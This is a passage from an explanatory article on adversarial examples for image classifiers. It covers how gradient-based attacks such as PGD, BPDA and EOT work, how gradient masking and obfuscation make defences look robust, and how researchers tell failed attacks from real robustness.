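# Gradient obfuscation and the choice of starting point in adversarial attacks

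## How gradient-based attacks search, and what their failure shows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have known of such inputs in neural networks since about 2013, and they still exist close to almost every picture that an ordinary image classifier labels correctly. The usual way to find them is a gradient-based attack, in which the attacker computes the gradient (how the classifier's error would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input), takes a small step in the direction that raises the error, and repeats from the new position.

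A gradient-based attack can fail to find an adversarial example for two reasons. The classifier may be robust, with no adversarial example within the allowed distance. Or the search may miss adversarial examples that do exist, for instance because the gradients along its route don't help find them, which researchers call gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. The starting point, the input from which the attack takes its first step, sometimes determines whether the search finds anything.

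### From picture to loss

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. For a colour photograph the input is a list x of numbers, one for the red, green and blue value of each pixel. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so x has 3,072 entries. A neural network turns this list into one score per class, the logits, and outputs the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities:

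pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a picture of a cat produces logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship. The probabilities are then about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

An attack also needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The most common loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, which is about 0.14 for the cat. Another is based on the margin, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. The margin is negative when the classifier is wrong. Here it is 4 − 2 = 2. If an attack changes the logits to 2.5 for cat and 3 for dog, the cross-entropy rises to about 1.0 and the margin falls to −0.5.

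### The perturbation budget

Attackers usually measure the size of a change to an input with a norm, which combines the changes to individual entries into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, the ℓ₂ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ₀ "norm" counts the entries that differ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm, and the inputs within that distance of x form the ε-ball.

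Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets an attacker change every value by at most 8 on the original scale, about 3% of the range. For example, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this for a linear score, a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 96 times the average weight size, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists an ordinarily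 trained network that correctly labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images, but 0.0% when an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took 98 models built for robustness from the same leaderboard, and their average accuracy under attack is 53.44%.

### Two ways to pose the problem

A fixed-budget attack looks for the worst input inside the ε-ball:

maximise L(x′, y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

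Here L is the loss, y the true label, x′ the changed input and d the number of entries. The last condition keeps x′ a valid image. A minimum-norm attack sets no budget and looks for the smallest change δ that causes an error, where C(x + δ) is the label that the classifier outputs:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

An attack with a fixed budget shows only whether it can fool the classifier on each image at that budget. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change gives a distance, and it succeeds at every budget at or above that distance. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats both as ways of handling a trade-off between a confident error and a small change. It compares attacks of both kinds by plotting robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the attack, against the budget ε. The curve starts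 at the classifier's ordinary accuracy when ε is zero and falls as ε grows.

### One step of projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard fixed-budget attack. For the ℓ∞ norm, one step is

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

The gradient ∇L is taken with respect to the image, so it has one entry for each colour value. Training uses gradients with respect to the network's weights, which stay fixed here. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves each colour value up or down by the step size η. The projection P then brings any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, back within those limits.

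*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used ε = 8 and η = 2 for CIFAR-10, on the scale of 0 to 255. With these settings, if the gradient for the earlier colour value of 120 is positive, the first step raises the value to 122. The attack recomputes the gradient for the whole image after each step, and as long as the sign stays positive, the value rises to 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would reach 130, but the projection returns it to 128. The paper used 7 steps to generate training images and 20 in its hardest test.

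The attack starts at x₀, which is usually either the original image or the original plus random noise within the budget, according to *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). In both cases, P projects onto a ball centred on the original image. The choice of x₀ changes where the attack takes its first gradient, and therefore the path it follows.

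### One step of a penalty method

The condition C(x + δ) ≠ y in the minimum-norm problem is awkward for gradient methods, since a label jumps from one value to another and has no useful slope. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore replaced the condition with a penalty. The attacker picks a wrong class t and solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · g(x′), where g(x′) = max( highest logit among the other classes − logit of t, 0 )

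The penalty g is positive while some other class beats t and zero once t leads. In plain gradient descent, one step is

x′ ← x′ − η · ( 2(x′ − x) + c · ∇g(x′) )

The first term in the bracket draws the image back towards the original, and the second, a penalty, moves it towards class t. At the original image the first term is zero, so only the penalty acts. Once t has the highest score, the penalty is flat and only the first term acts. The search therefore tends to settle near the boundary between the two classes, where the smallest successful change lies.

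The constant c sets how much the penalty counts relative to distance. With c = 0 the image never moves, and with a very large c the early steps move toward class t regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest c that still produces an error. Their experiments comparing penalties used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. To keep pixel values valid, they write x′ as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and run the descent on w. The form of the penalty also affects the quality of the results, which differed by a factor of three between the best of the seven they tried and the worst, cross-entropy.

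The starting point is the first value of x′, or of the corresponding w. There is no ε-ball to project onto here, so the search can begin at any valid image, while the distance term still measures distance from x. Carlini and Wagner drew random starting points from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) gives a general scheme for gradient-based attacks that begins with the choice of starting point, which can be the input itself, a randomly perturbed copy, or a sample of the target class.

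### What the attacker knows and wants

Both methods assume white-box access, in which the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can compute exact gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs, which may be probabilities or only a label. One option is to estimate the gradient from these outputs. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) shift the image both ways along a random direction, compare the two losses, and average over many directions. Another option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute network and tries it on the target.

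Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a test should give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, because a defender cannot count on keeping an algorithm secret. Robustness to every white-box attack implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. For example, one of the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy under a 7-step PGD attack computed on the network itself, and 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy.

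Attacks also differ in whether any wrong label counts as success (untargeted) or only a particular one does (targeted). In malware detection, for example, a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. PGD becomes targeted if the attacker lowers the loss for the target label t instead of raising it for the true label y. Any targeted success is also an untargeted one, so with ten classes an attacker can run nine targeted attacks, one for each wrong label, and keep the best result. This is often more thorough than a single untargeted run, but it takes more computation.

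### Why the search can get stuck

For some classifiers, the starting point doesn't matter. In logistic regression, which passes one weighted sum of the inputs through a smooth curve, the gradient has the same signs everywhere. A single step of size ε from the original image therefore gives the exact worst case in the ℓ∞ ball, and PGD from any other point in the ball would reach the same image, given enough steps. Goodfellow and colleagues named this one-step attack the fast gradient sign method. On a model that classifies handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

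Neural networks lack this property. They alternate weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU puts a fold in the function from image to logits, where the gradient can change abruptly. As a result, the loss over the ε-ball has many local maxima, points that no small step improves on even though a higher point may exist elsewhere. The search problem is therefore non-convex, which here means that following the slope upwards need not lead to the highest point. Attacks that minimise something, such as the margin or the penalised distance, have the same problem with local minima.

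A made-up case with two classes and one adjustable pixel shows how the starting point can decide whether a gradient-based attack succeeds. The pixel can move up to 8 steps either way from its original value, 0. The loss has a low peak of 0.4 at −3, a valley at +2 and a long climb to 1.5 at +8. With two classes, the classifier errs once the loss exceeds 0.69, so the only adversarial examples are at the far right of the range. An attack that starts at 0 follows the slope left and stops at −3, where the classifier is still correct. The same attack started from +4 moves right and succeeds.

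Mądry and colleagues found many separate local maxima of very similar height around the images they studied, and concluded that PGD works well in practice despite this problem. They add that their experiments do not rule out isolated, much higher maxima. Checking exactly whether a ReLU network is robust around an input is in general NP-complete, as *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large network.

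### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. Anyone can verify a success by feeding the changed image to the classifier, reading the label and measuring the distance, and this proves the vulnerability however crude the attack was. A failure does not prove that the classifier is robust on that image, because a better attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy counts every image on which the attack failed, so it is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. Similarly, the distance that a minimum-norm attack finds is an upper bound on the true smallest distance.

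Adding attacks can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy but never raise it, provided the evaluator counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of images correctly when they were unaltered, 56.1% after the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. Each figure was a valid upper bound on the same network's robust accuracy.

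The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on such networks. Uesato and colleagues call this discrepancy a model's obscurity to an attack, and define it as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack achieves, averaged over the data. In general, it can't be computed directly because the true worst-case loss is unknown.

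Corrections of this kind still happen to leading models, though they are smaller. In July 2026 Bunzel named MeanSparse, which adds an extra component to an already robust network, as the most robust CIFAR-10 model for perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, the standard battery of four attacks assembled by Croce and Hein. RobustBench also lists its accuracy under a stronger attack as 73.10%, which puts it second, behind a model at 73.71%.

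Certified methods overestimate the damage that any input in the ε-ball could do, so an image that passes is provably safe and the share that passes is a lower bound on robust accuracy (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). For one small network on RobustBench, this lower bound is 32.24%, close to the upper bound of 32.64% found by attack, but the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

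## What gradient masking and gradient obfuscation mean

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) used the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input according to the most similar training examples. The label changes only in jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, however, and an attacker can often find them using a smoothed version of the same classifier.

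Papernot and colleagues got around masking with a transfer attack. They trained a substitute network on labels collected from the defended model, then used adversarial examples made for the substitute to attack the defended model. They tested networks trained partly on images altered by the fast gradient sign method. When the training images had a budget of 0.15 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1) and the attack had a budget of 0.3, the direct attack fooled the network on 10.12% of images and the transfer attack on 38.54%, so the direct attack had missed adversarial examples. With a training budget of 0.3, the same two attacks succeeded on 0.91% and 1.31% of images. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training on small changes had masked the gradients, while training on larger ones had made the network harder to fool. However, both attacks took a single step, so the low success rates are weak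 evidence of robustness.

### The narrower term

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines obfuscated gradients as a special case of gradient masking, in which the design of a defence necessarily causes the masking. This distinguishes such defences from networks that learn misleading gradients during training. The designer may not have intended the masking. For example, someone who compresses images to remove an attacker's changes may not realise that compression also blocks the gradient.

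Later authors often blur the two terms, though the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) keeps the condition about design. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) uses "gradient obfuscation" for the same phenomena, and Croce and Hein treat "gradient obfuscation or masking" as one pitfall. Pintor and colleagues also count noisy gradients that arise from training, which Athalye and colleagues had left out. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines masking broadly to include gradients that are too small, are too noisy or point the wrong way, whether or not the defender intended this.

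The distinction has some practical use because an attacker who reads the defence's design can find and work around a component that blocks the gradient, while a network that has learned its misleading gradients may have no single part to replace. Masking can also occur in a network without any special defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes attacks on a ResNet-20, a common type of image classifier, with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker turn an image into any other image. Accuracy should fall to zero, but one iterative attack that used the cross-entropy loss left it at 16%.

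### Masking, robustness and local maxima

An attack can fail for reasons other than gradient masking. In the earlier made-up case with one adjustable pixel, an attack from 0 got stuck on a low peak even though the gradient was correct at every step. The cause was ordinary non-convexity, and starting at +4 solved it.

Now suppose a defence rounds the pixel to the nearest multiple of 4 before classifying it. The loss becomes a staircase, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the jumps. A gradient attack stays where it starts, whether that is 0 or +4, and succeeds only if it starts on the top stair. The adversarial example at +8 still exists, so this is masking. If the classifier were robust, the loss would stay below 0.69 (the threshold for an error) over the whole range, and no search could succeed.

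Real networks don't always fall into one of these cases. Athalye and colleagues include defences with smooth operations where the gradient exists but following it doesn't maximise the loss globally. Taken literally, that also describes ordinary non-convexity. The difference between obfuscation and ordinary non-convexity is partly a matter of degree, since an attack can stop at a local maximum and still do nearly as much damage as the best attack.

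Adversarial training is the hard case. It trains a network on adversarial examples, which the trainer computes afresh as the network changes. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, the trainer looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

where PGD approximates the inner maximum. Attackers find the resulting networks difficult. On CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues could push accuracy down only to 47% at ε = 0.031, which is 8/256 and so almost the same as the usual 8/255.

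They nevertheless judged that adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients. Their attacks succeeded on many images, and Mądry and colleagues had already run the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend for spotting masked gradients. Pintor and colleagues later ran 100 steps of PGD on another adversarially trained network. The attack converged smoothly, none of their six automatic indicators of failure went off, and accuracy was 48%. This evidence supports the claim that much of the robustness is real, but 47% is still only an upper bound on the first network's accuracy under attack. Training only on ℓ∞ changes also gives limited robustness to other kinds of changes.

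### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues described three types of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because a defence contains a step with no useful derivative or causes numerical errors. Many such defences put a preprocessing step g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so the system computes f(g(x)). JPEG compression is one such step. It rounds numbers, and rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

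The repair is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. A network computes its output in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass, which works through the same operations in reverse. The attacker leaves the forward pass alone and swaps the troublesome step for a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass. If g returns an image close to its input, the stand-in can simply be the identity function, which has a derivative of 1:

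∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker compresses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the compressed image and applies that gradient to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. When Athalye and colleagues also replaced the real forward pass with the stand-in, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

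Thermometer encoding needs a different stand-in. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) replaced each colour value with a list of zeros and ones, where the ones are like the marks that the liquid in a thermometer has passed. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10 and 0 otherwise, so 0.68 becomes 1111110000. At ε = 0.031, an attacker can raise 0.68 to 0.711, which turns the seventh entry into a 1. But the derivative at 0.68 is zero, because the code stays the same between 0.68 and 0.70.

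For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced entry k with

min( max( x − k/10, 0 ), 1 )

For x = 0.68 the first six entries become 0.58, 0.48, 0.38, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.08, and the rest are zero. Rounding every positive entry up to 1 gives back the original code. Each positive entry now has a slope of 1 with respect to the pixel, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the network's gradients for those entries. If the sum is positive, PGD raises the pixel. The attacker can flip the seventh entry, but that entry contributes nothing to the gradient until the pixel passes 0.70. The attack therefore relies on neighbouring entries to decide which way to move the pixel, which is crude but turned out to be good enough.

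Buckman and colleagues had built their own attack for these discrete inputs. Under that attack, a CIFAR-10 network with thermometer encoding but no adversarial training kept 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to cut accuracy to 1% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031, no better than an undefended network.

Buckman and colleagues also combined the encoding with adversarial training, and reported that this raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced an accuracy of about 80% with the original attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. This made the combination weaker than adversarial training alone. They attributed this to training against the weaker attack, which had left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

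### Stochastic gradients

A defence can also make random choices each time it classifies an image. The gradient then varies between runs, and the gradient from one run may point in the wrong direction for most others. One such defence, by Xie and colleagues, resizes a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and pads it with zeros, at a random position, to 331 by 331. Its designers tested an attack on a small fixed set of the roughly 12,500 combinations of size and position, and wrote that an attack over many more would be computationally impossible.

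The repair, called Expectation over Transformation or EOT, doesn't need to go through every combination. It aims at the average output over the random transformations t and uses the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ]

At each step, the attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient for each and moves along the mean of those gradients. Suppose that increasing one pixel's value helps the attack under 60% of the transformations and hurts it by the same amount under the other 40%. The gradient from a single draw then has the wrong sign for that pixel 40% of the time, but averaging over 100 independent draws reduces this to about 2%.

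On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack by Xie and colleagues, measured on images it originally got right. EOT reduced this accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

Another random defence, stochastic activation pruning, sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at every step and fixing a numerical error caused by dividing by numbers close to zero reduced the network's accuracy to 0% at the same budget.

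*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* points out that EOT gives a better estimate of the gradient at the current point, but no information about the gradient elsewhere. It reduces noise in the gradient but does not remove local maxima.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences run a long computation before they classify the image, feeding the output of each stage into the next. By the chain rule, its gradient is a product with one factor per stage. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000. The gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large, even though every stage is differentiable.

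Defense-GAN is a defence of this type. It uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image resembling the training data. To classify x, the defence searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, and passes G(z) to the classifier instead of x. This is supposed to remove the attacker's changes, because the generator produces only natural-looking images. The search takes many steps of gradient descent from several random starts. The Defense-GAN paper reports that an attack using gradients computed through all those steps, with no limit on how much it could change the image, fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time.

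A change of variables avoids the search. The attacker writes the image as x′ = G(z) and optimises z directly:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)) over z

The loss ℓ is low when the classifier errs. This is a penalty method like Carlini and Wagner's, except that every candidate is an image the generator can produce. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so the gradient has to pass through the generator only once. Athalye and colleagues started from the z whose image was closest to the original and ran 50,000 steps per image. They found an adversarial example every time, at an average distance only 1.46 times that needed for the unprotected classifier.

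However, these adversarial examples did not fool the actual Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search slightly changes even the generator's own images. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA with the identity function and succeeded on 45% of images. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, a similar defence built on a different kind of image model, and cut its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. The change of variables is the least proven of the repairs, since in these experiments it broke only an idealised version of one defence.

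### Nine defences from one conference

All of these defences come from a single case study. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks fully broke six of those seven defences and partly broke the other, Defense-GAN.

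| Defence | Test images | Budget | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ₂) | shattered | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | stochastic | 0% |
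| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ₂) | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | none found | 15% |

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and the ℓ₂ budgets are averages per pixel. The accuracies for thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend are for each defence on its own, though its designers also proposed combining it with adversarial training. The rows are hard to compare because they use different datasets and budgets. For example, Defense-GAN's 55% was measured on a much easier task than adversarial training's 47%.

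Cascade adversarial training, which trains a second network partly on adversarial examples from a first, shows that a network can have usable gradients and still be weak. Its designers reported 16% accuracy under a strong attack, and Athalye and colleagues could barely lower that figure. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

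Local intrinsic dimensionality is an unusual entry because its designers proposed it as a way of studying adversarial examples, not as a defence. It measures how an input's distances to its nearest neighbours are distributed, and adversarial examples tended to score differently from ordinary images. An attack that tried to lower the score by gradient descent failed every time. The score is differentiable, but its gradient is calculated from the input's current neighbours, and the best way to lower the score may be to move towards different ones. Athalye and colleagues instead ignored the score and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector based on the score classified 97% of them as ordinary.

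### Saturation in defensive distillation

Defensive distillation masks gradients simply by making a network's logits larger. It trains two networks, both with the logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. The second network is then used without this division. Because it learned to give confident answers with the division in place, its logits are about T times larger than they need to be. Carlini and Wagner checked this for T = 100 and found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

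Larger logits need not change any label, but they do change the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For true class y, Croce and Hein write it as

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the other classes i

The terms ∇z are gradients of the logits, and the probabilities p act as weights. With two classes and a gap of 40 between their logits, the wrong class has a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the whole gradient is smaller than the logit gradients by that factor. Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 and the weight p_y − 1 becomes zero. The attack then loses the part of the gradient that would push the true class's logit down.

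The wrong class's probability is tiny, but a 32-bit number can store it until the logit gap reaches about 104. Beyond that, it also becomes zero. The earlier cat picture had logits of 4, 2 and 0. Multiplying them by 100 gives 400, 200 and 0. The gap is then 200, so every entry of the computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD takes no step. Starting from a different point in the ε-ball helps only if the gap there is much smaller.

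The logit gradients ∇z_y and ∇zᵢ are unaffected, because the masking happens in the softmax. An attack on the margin uses their difference without the vanishing weights. Croce and Hein also divided the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that the scale of the logits cancels out. For the cat this ratio is (4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = 0.5, and it is still 0.5 when the logits are multiplied by 100.

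Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first broke defensive distillation by shrinking the softmax inputs and making two other small changes to an existing attack. The modified attack produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Pintor and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 images with a perturbation budget of 0.5. Robust accuracy was 95% under the original attack and 1% when the attack used the logits.

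The 95% accuracy was implausible because an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 1, can turn any digit into the same uniform grey image. The classifier gives that image a single label, which is wrong for about nine digits in ten.

Raising the temperature T made the older attack fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away, which also shows how masking differs from robustness. In the original tests of the defence on MNIST, raising T from 1 to 5 and then to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 24% and then to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later varied T over the same range with a stronger attack and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between T and the average distance from an image to its adversarial example.

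Saturation may not fully explain why attacks fail on distilled networks. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not say why. Papernot and colleagues had suggested that distillation also flattens the network's output near the training images. Their substitute networks, which were not distilled, avoided the problem at every temperature they tried.

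### Incorrect gradients through diffusion models

Diffusion-based purification, a more recent group of defences, combines randomness with a very long computation. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. The defence first adds random noise to the input to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove the noise in many small steps. An ordinary classifier labels the result. The best-known version is DiffPure.

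The usual ways around obfuscated gradients are harder to apply to diffusion-based purification. BPDA with the identity function works against blurring and JPEG compression because their output is close to their input. But diffusion models substantially change even unaltered images, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows, so the identity function approximates them poorly. Computing exact gradients takes a lot of memory because the backward pass uses intermediate results from every step. The DiffPure paper therefore used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this choice because the method depends on the quality of a numerical solver, and *ADBM* (2024) notes that later work found the resulting attack flawed.

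Checkpointing should solve the memory problem. The attacker stores only the image after each step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass, which takes longer but in principle gives the exact gradient. However, *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found faults in every earlier implementation it examined. Some faults were small, such as rounding in a widely used software library that could make the backward pass run the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Other attacks averaged too few random runs or failed to reuse the same noise in the backward pass.

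The most serious fault concerned defences that guide the purification by comparing the developing image with the input. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient. Standard software doesn't do this by default, so the calculation leaves out part of how the output depends on the input.

Kassis and colleagues corrected these faults and tested the defences on 256 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. They first judged each attack by a single random purification, as earlier work had done. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from a published 62.11% to 48.05%, even though they used 10 attack steps and earlier work had used up to 100. The robust accuracy of GDMP, a guided defence, fell from 24.53% to 19.53%. These comparisons are the clearest evidence that incorrect gradients had inflated the published figures.

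The larger drops have more than one cause. Under a stricter rule, an attack succeeds if any of ten purifications leads to a wrong label. By this measure, Kassis and colleagues lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 36.91% to 17.19%, but the older figure came from PGD and theirs from AutoAttack. Plain BPDA had lowered accuracy to 32.81%, so its deliberately rough gradient worked better than the supposedly exact one in earlier software.

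MimicDiffusion builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance. Its accuracy fell from 92.67% to 2.73% in a test that also switched to the stricter rule, this time with 128 purifications. With a majority vote over the purifications, which favours the defender, accuracy was 25.78%, so the stricter rule alone can't explain the fall.

Whether this counts as gradient masking depends on the definition. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey and testing toolkit, classifies it that way. But much of the problem was in the attackers' software, and the defended models had useful gradients once someone computed them correctly. Kassis and colleagues argue that these gradients even steer the diffusion model itself into producing images that the classifier gets wrong.

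Correct gradients did not remove all of the robustness. With a majority vote over ten purifications, DiffPure still had 39.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues lowered this further by also changing the kind of perturbation. They limited visible difference instead of the change to each pixel, and spread smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's added noise hides less well. DiffPure's robust accuracy then fell to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. This result uses a different threat model, so it doesn't measure robustness at ε = 8/255. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a standard diffusion purifier under the same kind of attack, and proposes a purifier that is substantially more robust.

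## Telling a failed attack from a robust model

When an attack fails on most images, researchers can check the result by looking for outcomes that should not occur if the attack works properly, or by running the attack on a problem with a known answer. Both methods can expose a bad evaluation, but neither can prove that a classifier is robust.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients. None of these should appear if attacks find the worst input available to them.

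Two signs of a failed attack come from comparing it with other attacks. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, which can correct its direction as it goes. If it does, the iterative attack has probably got stuck at a local maximum. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one either, because an attacker with full access to the network can always ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack. For example, the transfer attack by Papernot and colleagues fooled one network nearly four times as often as the direct attack did.

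Two more signs of a failed attack are a success rate that doesn't clearly rise with a much larger budget and a success rate below 100% with no limit at all. The rate should rise because a larger ε-ball contains the smaller one. It should reach 100% without a limit because the attacker can then replace a picture of a cat with a real photograph of a dog that the classifier labels "dog".

The remaining sign of a failed attack is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more points from the ε-ball. If none of these points is adversarial, that is little evidence that the model is robust. If adversarial examples fill one part in 100,000 of the ball, 100,000 random draws miss all of them 37% of the time. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, adversarial examples may fill a far smaller part.

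A sign of gradient obfuscation can also appear when the gradients are informative. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked an object detector built as a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Ten steps of PGD cut its accuracy score by 92.0%, while a stronger attack with 100 steps cut it by only 89.4%. But both attacks were designed to lower the network's total confidence in its detections, and the stronger attack did this better, removing 89% of the detections compared with 29%. Kang and Baek argue that the gradients are informative, partly because more steps consistently remove more detections. Comparing weak and strong attacks is a fair test only if the attack's loss and the reported score measure nearly the same thing.

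### A defence that shows none of the signs

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used the list as a checklist anyway, and gives a counterexample.

The counterexample is parametric noise injection, a defence that adds fresh random noise to the network's weights each time it classifies an image. A weight v becomes

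ṽ = v + α · η

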